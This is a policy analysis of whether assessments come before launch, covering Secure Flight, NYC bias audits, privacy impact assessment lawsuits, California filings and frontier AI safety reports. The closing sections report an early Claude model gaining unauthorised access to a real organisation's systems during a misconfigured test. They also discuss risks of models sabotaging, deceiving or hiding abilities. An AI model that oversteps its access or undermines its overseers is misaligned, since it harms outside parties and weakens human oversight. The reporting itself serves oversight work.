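Congress can attach a condition to a single programme, which is harder to avoid than a general rule. It did this twice with passenger screening. Since the late 1990s, airlines had checked passengers themselves, using watch lists and rules about suspicious bookings. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which later became part of DHS, began to develop a government-run replacement called CAPPS II.

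The appropriations act for fiscal year 2004 froze the money for deploying CAPPS II until GAO had reported on eight conditions. They included privacy, data accuracy and passengers' ability to challenge a mistake, according to Government Executive's *Report renews questions about passenger-screening system* (2004). In February 2004, GAO (2004) found that TSA had fully addressed one of the eight, by setting up an internal oversight board. DHS cancelled CAPPS II that August.

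The funding freeze was probably not the only reason CAPPS II was cancelled. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005) attributes the cancellation to "a variety of delays and challenges", and the programme had met only one of its eight conditions, so it had problems besides funding. But without the freeze, TSA could have started using CAPPS II while it worked on the other seven conditions.

### Ten conditions for Secure Flight

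TSA announced Secure Flight as the replacement. It would compare passengers' details with the government's consolidated watch list, which airlines could not use. In October 2004 Congress set ten conditions for it. TSA could test the system but could not spend money putting it into operation until GAO reported that the system met all ten, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Airline screening fails privacy test, new report says*. Congress repeated the requirement in every annual appropriations act up to fiscal year 2009.

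Most of the conditions concerned the system rather than the paperwork. TSA needed a way for passengers to clear their names, a limit on false matches, protection against hackers and staff abuse, and a design that raised no specific privacy concerns. It also needed stress tests and realistic cost estimates. Secure Flight's complaints process had to meet GAO's standards, whereas a PIA can satisfy section 208 even if the complaints process it describes is poor.

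For each condition, GAO listed the main tasks, looked up the relevant federal guidance and best practice, and asked TSA for documents that GAO's auditors could verify. In the later reviews, it rated a condition "generally achieved" only if TSA had completed all the main tasks, and "conditionally achieved" if TSA had completed some and had a definite plan for the rest.

| Date of GAO's finding | Result | Status of the system |
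|---|---|---|
| March 2005 | 1 of 10 conditions addressed, 9 under way | Launch planned for August 2005 |
| Early January 2009 | 5 of 10 not achieved | Not shown to be ready |
| Late January 2009 | 6 achieved, 3 conditionally, 1 not achieved | Launched with one airline on 27 January |
| May 2009 | 9 achieved, 1 conditionally | Adding flights and airlines |
| April 2010 | All 10 achieved | Checking all domestic passengers for 39 US airlines |

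TSA made little progress for some time after the first of these reviews. In February 2006 GAO reported that it still could not assess how TSA was addressing privacy concerns, and that TSA had not finished its policy on complaints. TSA suspended development early that year. Nextgov's *GAO* (2006) reports that, as of June, TSA had made none of the improvements GAO recommended in March 2005. In February 2008 GAO found that the programme was more disciplined, but that its schedule had slipped and its cost estimates did not fully follow best practice.

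On 24 September 2008, DHS certified that Secure Flight met all ten conditions. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) reports that GAO then checked and told congressional staff on 7 January 2009 that TSA had generally not achieved five of them. If Congress had accepted the word of the department that wanted to launch the program, TSA could have launched it with half the conditions unmet.

### How firm was the condition?

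Secure Flight launched before it met all ten of Congress's conditions. In late January 2009, GAO concluded that TSA had done enough to begin initial operations, although one condition was unmet and three depended on unfinished work. TSA started with a limited number of domestic flights on one airline, which was a sensible compromise because a small launch put few passengers at risk. But GAO no longer held TSA to the conditions as Congress had written them.

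Descriptions of the law also differ on who had the final say. According to the Associated Press story in The Spokesman-Review, spending depended on GAO's report. GAO (2010) describes a requirement that the Secretary of Homeland Security certify the ten conditions before deployment, with GAO reviewing the programme separately. Under GAO's description, the department that wanted the system could clear it for deployment itself, and GAO could only tell Congress that it had done so too early.

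President Bush went further in a signing statement (White House, 2004), saying the executive branch would treat the section as advisory to the extent that it let an agent of Congress block the programme. He cited the Supreme Court's 1983 *Chadha* decision, which limits Congress's power to control the executive without passing a new law. The objection was serious because GAO is part of the legislative branch.

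TSA nevertheless waited. It had to return to Congress for money every year, and a committee that felt ignored could have cut its budget without GAO's help. The condition therefore had more force in practice than the president's lawyers thought it had in law. An agency with its own source of income, or a company, would have had less reason to wait.

### What the delay achieved

Secure Flight launched 41 months later than planned, but it would almost certainly have been late even without the gate. In March 2005, TSA had not finished defining what the system should do, designed its stress tests or decided how airlines would send it passenger data. The planned date had already slipped by about four months.

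But the conditions gave GAO a reason to keep checking and TSA a reason to respond. Route Fifty's *DHS* (2006) reported that TSA had suspended development in response to privacy and management concerns from GAO and others. In March 2009, GAO sent DHS a draft report that listed six conditions as achieved. TSA then did more work and sent documents on four conditions, and it had achieved nine by the time GAO published the report in May. The program had already launched, but most airlines had yet to join.

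The design also became narrower. In 2005 TSA was considering whether to include the airlines' old rules about suspicious bookings and whether to use personal data bought from companies. The 2009 system left out the booking rules. TSA may have had several reasons, but a simpler system made the ten conditions easier to meet.

One of GAO's criticisms came too late to act on. TSA had organised its cost estimate by type of work, such as engineering, but best practice was to organise it by product, so that managers could see what each part of the system cost. GAO and the department's cost analysts agreed that redoing the estimate would take too long and cost too much, and GAO accepted it in 2010 as good enough.

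The delay also left airlines doing the checks with a smaller watch list and inconsistent methods until Secure Flight took over. One purpose of the new system was to reduce the number of passengers wrongly matched to the list, so people who shared a name with a suspect may have waited years longer for relief. Whether the delay was worth it depends on how badly the 2005 version would have worked, which is unknown because TSA had not finished testing it.

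### Tests that need no permission

Congress had to let TSA test Secure Flight before it met the conditions, since some of them required tests. But TSA used real people's data, and during the tests a TSA contractor collected more than 100 million commercial records, with names, dates of birth and telephone numbers, without telling the public, according to GAO (2005). GAO raised the problem with TSA on 10 June 2005, and TSA published corrected privacy notices 12 days later.

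The spending condition could not have prevented this because it applied only to deployment. Congress could have added a smaller condition for the tests, such as requiring an approved list of the data TSA would use. TSA would then have had to decide on the list before the contractor collected any data.

GAO's access to the files also mattered. EPIC, a privacy organisation, had asked for the PIA that TSA was preparing for CAPPS II, but Bamberger and Mulligan note that a federal court in 2006 let the agency withhold it because it predated a final decision. Outsiders therefore could not read the draft while it might still have influenced the design. GAO, however, could examine the programme's documents and interview its managers while TSA was still building the system.

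### A vote that depends on publication

The Pelosi Amendment, a 1989 US law, restricts how the US votes at multilateral development banks such as the World Bank, which lend money for dams, roads and power stations. The US representative at a bank may not vote for a project with significant environmental effects unless an assessment has been available for at least 120 days before the vote.

The fixed period gives people near a dam, and the groups that support them, four months to read the assessment and object while the bank can still refuse the loan. OMB's deadline gave the public no such period, because it only required agencies to send their PIAs to OMB. The representative can apply the 120-day rule by comparing two dates, which takes no technical expertise, but a poor assessment passes if it is available on time.

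However, other countries can approve a loan without the US vote, so a project with a late assessment may lose only American support. The rule has more force if a bank wants that support enough to build the 120 days into its own timetable for every borrower. It is hard to say how much earlier borrowers now finish their assessments because of the rule. A researcher could measure the time between publication and the board date before and after the rule took effect, and compare the change with that for similar projects at development banks in which the US is not a member.

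### Permission to operate

A US federal computer system normally needs an authorisation to operate, in which a senior official reviews the risks and formally accepts them. This step is a promising place to enforce the timing of a privacy impact assessment (PIA) because it already exists and officials take computer security seriously. If the official refuses to sign without a finished PIA, the system can't start operating.

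In its 2022 review of 24 agencies, GAO found that many did not fully provide for privacy officials' input when they authorised systems that hold personal data. Agencies were generally better at having a policy on PIAs than at coordinating privacy with security, budgets and staffing. At an agency with this gap, the security team can approve a system without hearing from the privacy office, and the PIA becomes a separate task that staff may forget.

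Five agencies told GAO that cloud services and repurposed software may never reach the official. A cloud service runs on a supplier's computers, so a team can subscribe to it and start work without installing anything that the security office would notice. Existing software already has an authorisation, and nobody needs to ask for another when staff begin to use it differently. Suppose an agency buys a program to search its own case files and later connects it to a database of home addresses. Staff can now use the program to find out where people live, even though the computers and the supplier are the same.

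The PIA rules cover much of this, because the changes that call for a new PIA under Bolten's memo include merging databases, adding commercial data and significant new uses. But the agency has to recognise the change as significant, and there is an exception for staff who occasionally look people up in a commercial database with existing technology. Each search may be harmless, but it is unclear when hundreds of them become a routine that needs a PIA.

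An agency could close part of this gap by making the authorisation cover a purpose as well as a machine. Officials would then have to sign again before the machine could access a new data source. This would add to the many requests they already handle, so it would work best if the agency limited the requirement to sensitive sources such as location or health data.

### When the council has a queue

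In some US cities, surveillance technology needs approval from the elected council, which first reads a report on the technology's effects. San Diego adopted such an ordinance in 2022. It covered tools the city already used as well as new ones, and the city amended it after a backlog built up.

A city with 300 existing tools and an advisory board that can review two a month would need 12 and a half years to review them all. If departments also wanted to buy 30 new tools a year, the board's 24 annual reviews wouldn't cover even the new requests, and it would never reach the existing tools.

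The council then has to choose between several bad options. If it enforces the deadline, it must switch off tools that may include ordinary door cameras or emergency equipment. If it extends the deadline, the city keeps using unassessed tools and departments learn that the deadline can move. It can also approve the reports in batches without reading them closely, which makes approval a formality. Or it can narrow the definition of surveillance, which is often reasonable, since a door lock with a camera needs less scrutiny than face recognition. But departments will press for exemptions for the tools they would least like to explain in public.

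The board would do better to review the riskiest tools first. If 30 of the 300 could do serious harm, it could review those 30 in 15 months. New purchases would still need review, so the council would have to hire staff, let the city's privacy officer handle routine requests, or buy fewer tools.

### Paying the assessors

The gates with the most thorough checks had far more staff time per project. GAO's audit work for three of its reports on a single programme, Secure Flight (2005, 2009 and 2010), took about two and a half years in total. OMB had about four months for more than 300 PIAs. Checking systems across the government as thoroughly as GAO did would be very expensive, and for most systems a waste of money.

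Agencies' privacy offices are closer to OMB's position than to GAO's. In the 2022 survey, 17 of the 24 agencies told GAO they had trouble hiring privacy staff, 15 had trouble keeping them and 14 had trouble training them. Money alone will not solve these problems quickly, because a newly funded post may stay empty for months and a new analyst has to learn how the agency's systems work.

The source of the money affects assessors' independence too. Congress funds GAO separately from DHS, so TSA could not punish GAO for a bad score. A privacy office competes for money with the programmes it reviews, and its superiors may see it as a cause of delay. If each project were charged a fee, the assessment budget would grow with the number of projects. A fee of one per cent on the $358 million TSA had received for Secure Flight by 2010 would have raised about $3.6 million, enough to employ four analysts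 for five years at $180,000 a year each.

If the project team chooses the assessor who receives the fee, the assessor has a reason to please the team. The money can also come with a tight deadline, as it does when sponsors pay for a faster NEPA review. It would be safer for the budget office to collect the fee when it releases the project's first funds and pass it to an assessor the team did not choose. The assessor could then start work while the team was still choosing a design.

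## Can audits, publication and lawsuits enforce the timing?

Auditors, courts and members of the public usually learn of a system after it is in use. They can sometimes make an organisation produce a missing assessment, and one US agency produced one nine days after two employees sued. But they rarely know enough before launch to object, or have the power to stop the launch. California now requires companies to report their assessments to a regulator, but companies can file these reports after launch.

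### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, relies on publication and complaints. It covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. An employer may not use such a tool until an independent auditor has checked it for bias, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. The employer must have the audit repeated every year, post a summary online and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

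The audit has to come before use, but the employer can go ahead whatever the result, because the law sets no minimum ratio. Federal discrimination cases often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so an employer that posts a lower one may be giving rejected candidates evidence for a lawsuit. Such a suit can cost much more than the penalty for not posting, which is $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single violation.

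Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies. It applies only if they rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one will need an audit.

### A search of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested how many employers' audits and notices a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students investigated 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the results and invited employers to correct them. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

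The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have had an audit and kept it private, or posted it where the students didn't find it. Some employers may have sent their notices to candidates by email or post. Some of these explanations are lawful and others are not, and an outsider cannot tell which applies. The researchers call this "null compliance".

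Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used these tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for New York jobs in order to comply. The law seems to have kept a tool out of use in at least that case.

The audits that employers posted were probably more favourable than average. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below that level. Some of their clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

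The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so we can learn little from it about shops or warehouses. A year later, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find, a total of 44 reports. Neither total shows how many audits came before first use.

### The city's enforcement

Candidates who don't know that software scored their applications are unlikely to complain about a missing audit. *Null Compliance* reports no known complaints to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

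In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits city agencies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement and found it ineffective. The auditors had made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75 per cent never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Staff told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm advises employers on these audits.)

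The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department had taken the names from publications by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published audits. Publication thus gave the city companies to check, but reviewing those 32, however thoroughly, could not have found an employer that used a tool with no audit.

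The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly and to monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year. It would not research why complaints were so rare, set up a process to look for violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the possible violations the auditors had found. The first two steps would have been the most likely to uncover missing audits. *Null Compliance* describes the department as having no legal power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state's auditors concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

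The department has since become generally more aggressive under a new commissioner, with more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). It is unclear whether this extends to hiring tools.

Connecticut has borrowed from New York's law but left out the audit. From October 2027, its employers must give notice when they use such tools, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Connecticut courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. An employer there could therefore benefit from testing early, whereas in New York a published audit may mainly help people who sue the employer.

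### Suing over a missing PIA

Anyone suing over a missing PIA must show a concrete injury to have standing, as NEPA plaintiffs must. EPIC, a privacy organisation, failed this test twice.

In the first case, EPIC asked a court to stop President Trump's commission on election integrity, set up in May 2017, from collecting voter data until it had done a PIA. The trial judge accepted that EPIC had standing but refused the request, because the commission was probably not an "agency", according to the appeal opinion on FindLaw. That December the appeals court upheld the refusal for a different reason, according to Justia's summary of *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Presidential Advisory Commission on Election Integrity* (2017). It held that section 208 protects individuals' privacy, that EPIC was not a voter, and that Congress had not meant to protect an interest in public oversight like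 EPIC's.

The appeals court had ruled only on the injunction, so the case continued until the president disbanded the commission eight days later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Presidential Advisory Commission on Election Integrity*. EPIC says its first filing had already led the commission to suspend collection and delete the data it held (EPIC, 2017). If so, the suit achieved more before the courts ruled than it did through their rulings. But many states and more than 150 members of Congress also opposed the collection, so the filing may not have been the only cause.

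The second case concerned a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. EPIC argued that the government had to give the public a PIA before the commerce secretary announced the question. CNN (2019) reported that the trial judge disagreed and accepted the government's view that it had to update its PIAs before collecting answers, not before choosing what to ask. Under that reading, officials could meet the requirement even if they finished the PIA after printing the forms.

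In June 2019 the appeals court ordered the judge to dismiss the case because EPIC had not identified a concrete injury to any of its members, according to Justia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. US Department of Commerce* (2019). Other laws protect census answers, and the court thought it speculative that the Census Bureau would break them because of a late PIA. The government dropped the question that July, but that followed a Supreme Court ruling in a related case, as EPIC acknowledges.

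Environmental plaintiffs can sue over a missing assessment more easily than privacy plaintiffs can, as Judge Randolph Moss explained in a later ruling, *Doe v. Office of Personnel Management* (FindLaw). Someone who lives beside a planned dam can sue over a missing environmental impact statement because the dam would affect their property, and they need not prove that the study would have stopped it. Someone whose details are in an unassessed database usually faces only a risk of future harm, and must show both that the agency's action substantially increased the risk and that the resulting risk is substantial. A PIA is supposed to contain much of the evidence for this, such as who can see the data and how the agency protects it.

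Courts may be more receptive when someone has already obtained the data. In December 2025 a New York judge refused to dismiss a union's suit over the Department of Government Efficiency's access to federal personnel records, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access* (2025). But the union was challenging the access itself, so a win would not establish a right to a PIA.

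### The personnel office's email system

On 23 January 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, announced that it was testing a way to email all civilian federal employees from one address. It had not prepared a PIA. It soon used the system to offer employees pay until September if they resigned.

Two employees sued on 27 January. On 4 February they asked Judge Moss to halt the system until OPM had completed and published a PIA. OPM filed a PIA with the court on 5 February, dated the same day. On 6 February the judge refused to halt the system because OPM had now completed and published the PIA.

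OPM's lawyers argued that it had never needed a PIA because section 208 covers data about the public, not government employees, according to Government Executive's *OPM asks to dismiss email server lawsuit, citing misinterpretation of law* (2025). OMB's guidance does exempt internal systems. But according to the complaint, the emails also reached contractors, state employees and Library of Congress staff. In a footnote, Moss noted that an earlier PIA might have led OPM to notice and exclude government addresses belonging to people outside the executive branch. The plaintiffs had not made this argument, so he did not rule on it.

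The plaintiffs added five people from outside the executive branch to the case and argued that the new PIA was inadequate. That assessment described replies to the emails as voluntary, but a message later that month asked employees to list about five things they had done the previous week, and the plaintiffs said some agencies had ordered staff to answer. OPM published an updated PIA on 28 February. Judge Moss found no evidence that OPM or its lawyers had acted in bad faith. On 22 December he dismissed the case for lack of standing and refused to let the plaintiffs request documents about the system's security.

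The suit almost certainly produced the PIA, or at least hastened it, since OPM submitted it in response to the plaintiffs' motion. But the PIA appeared one day before the original deadline for accepting the resignation offer, which about 75,000 employees eventually took, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawsuit Over OPM’s Use of Mass Email System Dismissed* (2025). An agency that expects this outcome could write a PIA only if somebody sues.

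Privacy plaintiffs can therefore sue too early or too late. The harm is speculative until the agency collects data, and once it has, the agency can publish a PIA and leave the judge with nothing to order.

### Advice and approval

Inspectors general and state comptrollers normally give advice that agencies can reject, as ICE did when it refused to stop using location data. The advice also tends to come late. The state's audit of Local Law 144 appeared 29 months after the law took effect, so an employer could have used an unaudited tool for more than two years before the auditors reported how little the city was checking.

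Agencies then need time to act on an audit. The New York City Comptroller's *Follow-up Audit Report on the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection’s Enforcement* (2022) appeared in October, more than three years after the original June 2019 audit of the department's work on sick leave. The recommendations seem to have worked, since the comptroller later cited the department's stronger enforcement of the sick leave law as a success of its follow-up audits.

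The city has made slower progress on AI. By August 2026 it had only partly carried out the state comptroller's 2023 recommendations about the city's use of AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*). The city had begun a process for assessing the risks of AI tools, but some of these assessments were voluntary, according to the Route Fifty version of the article.

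GAO's recommendations have had mixed results too. TSA eventually met Congress's conditions for Secure Flight, but GAO still lists its advice to OMB about PIAs as open. These cases are too few to show how often agencies follow audit advice.

An overall acceptance rate could also mislead. New York's department accepted 77 per cent of the recommendations on hiring tools in full, but the ones it turned down make that figure less encouraging. Accepting a recommendation is only a promise to act on it. To learn whether audits affect timing, one would need to know when the agency carried out each recommendation and whether the system kept running in the meantime.

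An auditor can act before launch if the law requires the auditor's approval to launch. Local Law 144 requires the employer to get an audit, but not a good result. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.5 meets the requirement once the auditor has finished and the employer has posted the summary. Congress went further with Secure Flight by making funding depend on GAO's findings. If approval is required, the auditor has to examine every system instead of a sample, so this approach makes most sense for a small number of high-risk systems.

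### Filing with California's regulator

California requires businesses to report on their assessments even if nobody complains. Businesses covered by the state's privacy law must assess the risks before they begin any of six kinds of high-risk processing, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). The rules took effect on 1 January 2026. By 1 April 2028, businesses must send the regulator a summary and attest that they completed the required assessments, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The table combines the dates given by Alston & Bird (2026) and BCLP.

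| High-risk processing began | Assessment due | Summary and attestation due |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 31 December 2027 | 1 April 2028 |
| In 2026 or 2027 | Before processing starts | 1 April 2028 |
| In 2028 or later | Before processing starts | 1 April of the following year |

The first row allows retrospective assessments for processing that was already under way. In the other rows, the assessment must come first, but the regulator hears about it only afterwards. A company that began on 2 January 2026 has almost 27 months to file. From 2028, companies will have between three and 15 months, depending on when in the year they start.

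The filing still gives companies a reason to do the assessment. A member of the executive team must sign the attestation under penalty of perjury, according to LexBlog. An executive who could be prosecuted for a false statement will probably ask staff whether the assessments exist. The regulator also gets a record of every company that files, so it does not have to wait for a complaint. But a company that wrongly believes it has no high-risk processing will not file.

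An executive could also truthfully attest in March 2028 that an assessment exists even if staff wrote it a year after the processing began. The authorities can obtain the full reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2025). To catch a late assessment, they would have to compare the report's date with the date the processing began.

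## Are frontier AI models assessed before release?

Frontier AI developers generally test their models before release, but outsiders often have only the developer's word for it. In 2025, Google and xAI published safety reports weeks after launching major models, and OpenAI launched one without a safety report. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a report by launch day, but nobody has to approve it. When releases stopped in 2026, either the developer held the model back or the US government intervened without publishing its standards.

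### Rules in California, New York, Europe and Washington

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report on their websites "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified model, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A system card, the report on capabilities, risks and safety tests that many developers already publish, can meet the reporting requirement. The developers above the revenue threshold must also publish and follow a framework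 for managing these risks.

The word "concurrently" allows a developer to publish the report at the same time as it releases the model to customers, so the public is not guaranteed any time to read the report and object before release. By contrast, US law requires a dam's assessment to be published 120 days before the United States can vote for the loan.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* confirms that it has the same trigger point, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks and reports as identical. New York differs mainly in enforcement. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls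 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It could clarify, for example, how much a developer can change a model before needing a new report.

The EU's AI Act, whose rules the law firm Steptoe calls the closest existing legislation to California's, has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce any "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice adds a deadline. Its signatories promise to write a model report before they place a model on the EU market, and to give it to the European Commission's AI Office by then. A signatory acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains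 this promise, and Meta refused to sign.

The US has no such federal statute. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models the framework covers. Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. The order does not mention a written assessment. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but has not published it, so outsiders do not know which models it covers (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

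| | California | New York | EU | US framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
| Trigger point | Deployment | Deployment | Placing on the EU market | Release to trusted partners |
| Developer provides | Transparency report | Transparency report | Model report, under the code | Access to the model |
| Recipient | The public | The public | AI Office | Federal agencies |
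| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | Commission can request withdrawal and fine a provider that refuses | None in the order |

None of these rules makes release depend on an official's approval. The European Commission comes closest to having that power, but it can request the withdrawal only of models already on the market. Under the Act as adopted, it also could not fine providers of these models until August 2026.

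California's penalty is small for the companies that would pay it. The maximum is $1 million per violation, according to BillTrack50's summary of the law. A company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold takes in that much in about 17 and a half hours, and launching a week early could easily be worth more. The EU's 3 per cent penalty is a much larger threat because it grows with the company's revenue.

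### Releases and their reports

The table compares the launch dates of five models with the dates of their safety reports. The first three models came out before California's law took effect.

| Model | Developer | Launch | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025, as "experimental" | 16 April 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | No system card |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
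| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | Same day |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February 2026 | Same day |

Each of the three 2025 developers gave an explanation. Google called the March version of Gemini an experiment and said it would publish a report when the model became generally available. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a system card because it was not a frontier model, although the company later published some of the model's safety results online. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results for about six weeks.

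Like the US agencies that reclassified their AI systems, Google and OpenAI decided for themselves whether they had to produce a report. California's threshold leaves developers less discretion because it is a fixed amount of computing, but they measure that amount themselves, and outsiders seldom know how much computing a model took.

The system cards for the two 2026 releases were on time. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) is dated launch day, and the blogger thezvi reports in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that Anthropic published a 212-page card with Opus 4.6. This is weak evidence that the law changed anything, because both companies usually published system cards at launch before it took effect. A better test would be whether Google and xAI, which were late in 2025, have published on launch day since. Researchers would need to check every release by every covered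 developer, including minor updates that companies may not consider new models.

### Late reports and late tests

As with Canada's algorithmic impact assessments, a late report does not prove that the testing was late. Google said in early April 2025 that it had already tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but nobody outside the company could check this. A report published on launch day at least shows that the tests in it took place before launch.

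Anthropic met California's deadline for the transparency report on Opus 4.6, but an outside review of one of the most serious risks came too late for the launch decision. Anthropic published the model's system card on 5 February 2026 and wrote a separate report on the risk of sabotage, meaning the risk that the model would secretly undermine the people using it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a version of that report dated 11 February. Anthropic sent METR a revised version on 3 March, and METR published its review on 12 March, five weeks after launch (METR, 2026).

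The tests can also go wrong without anyone noticing for months. In January 2026, during a test of its hacking skills, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had set up the test wrongly. Anthropic found the incident only in August, as it explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), so the February system card could not have covered it.

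Anthropic had already searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents and reported three in July. While gathering material to share with METR, it came across transcripts that this search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. An outside evaluator's request led to the discovery of the missed transcripts, which is an argument for involving evaluators before launch.

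The incident also shows that a model can harm outsiders before release. The organisation whose systems Claude entered was not a customer and had not agreed to take part in a test. The Secure Flight tests likewise affected people outside the programme before it launched.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Five days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged the release had broken SB 53. The group claimed that OpenAI had not put required safeguards in place before deployment. It did not claim that the system card was late.

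The argument depends on OpenAI's safety framework, which California's SB 53 requires it to follow. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "high" capability in cyber-security. According to the Midas Project, the framework requires special safeguards to prevent any such model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have implemented them. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about compliance (Fortune, 2026).

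OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it did not believe the model had this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card.

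That reply may be right, but it exposes a weakness in the law. OpenAI wrote the rule, found it unclear and explained its preferred reading in the document released with the model. A framework does little to restrain a launch if the developer can settle its ambiguities on launch day. The system card also describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks", which gives the Midas Project's reading some support. The phrase does not settle the matter, though, because working for hours while a user can step in is not quite the same as working independently.

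Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53. The Midas Project could publicise its complaint but could not ask a judge to fine OpenAI or halt the model. The attorney general would have to show what the framework required, because comparing two dates would not be enough. Data protection regulators have the same difficulty when a company has done an assessment badly.

### When is a model released?

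A frontier model usually reaches people in stages. The developer's own staff use it first, followed by outside testers, selected customers, subscribers and finally anyone who wants to build a product with it. The developer could call the start of any of these stages the release date.

GPT-5.3-Codex went through several of these stages. OpenAI describes it in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) as the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", so staff must have been using early versions before the launch on 5 February. thezvi noted that at launch customers could use it only inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and outside programmers could not yet build it into their own products.

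California's law covers the later stages fairly well. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or test the model. A limited release to paying customers would therefore count as deployment, whatever the developer called it. If the law had applied in March 2025, labeling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" would probably not have allowed Google to delay the report on it.

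Internal use is harder to deal with. A model that writes its developer's code and runs its experiments has access to things most customers never see, including the systems that train its successors. Anthropic claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that internal use is more likely than external use to lead to a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. If so, an assessment on the day of public release comes after the riskier use has begun.

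That report covered an unreleased system called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest released model at the time. It has a section on how the company reviews models before internal deployment. Anthropic publishes these reports periodically instead of with each release. This one, published on 14 August, described the models that existed on 15 July, so it gave the public some information about a model that had no launch date. Other developers use their models internally too. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies.

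SB 53 covers internal use, but with a looser deadline. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, and how it reviews its assessments before extensive internal use. The developer must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. A company that began using a new model internally on 2 January could therefore send the summary at the end of March, by which time the model could have written much of the code for its successor.

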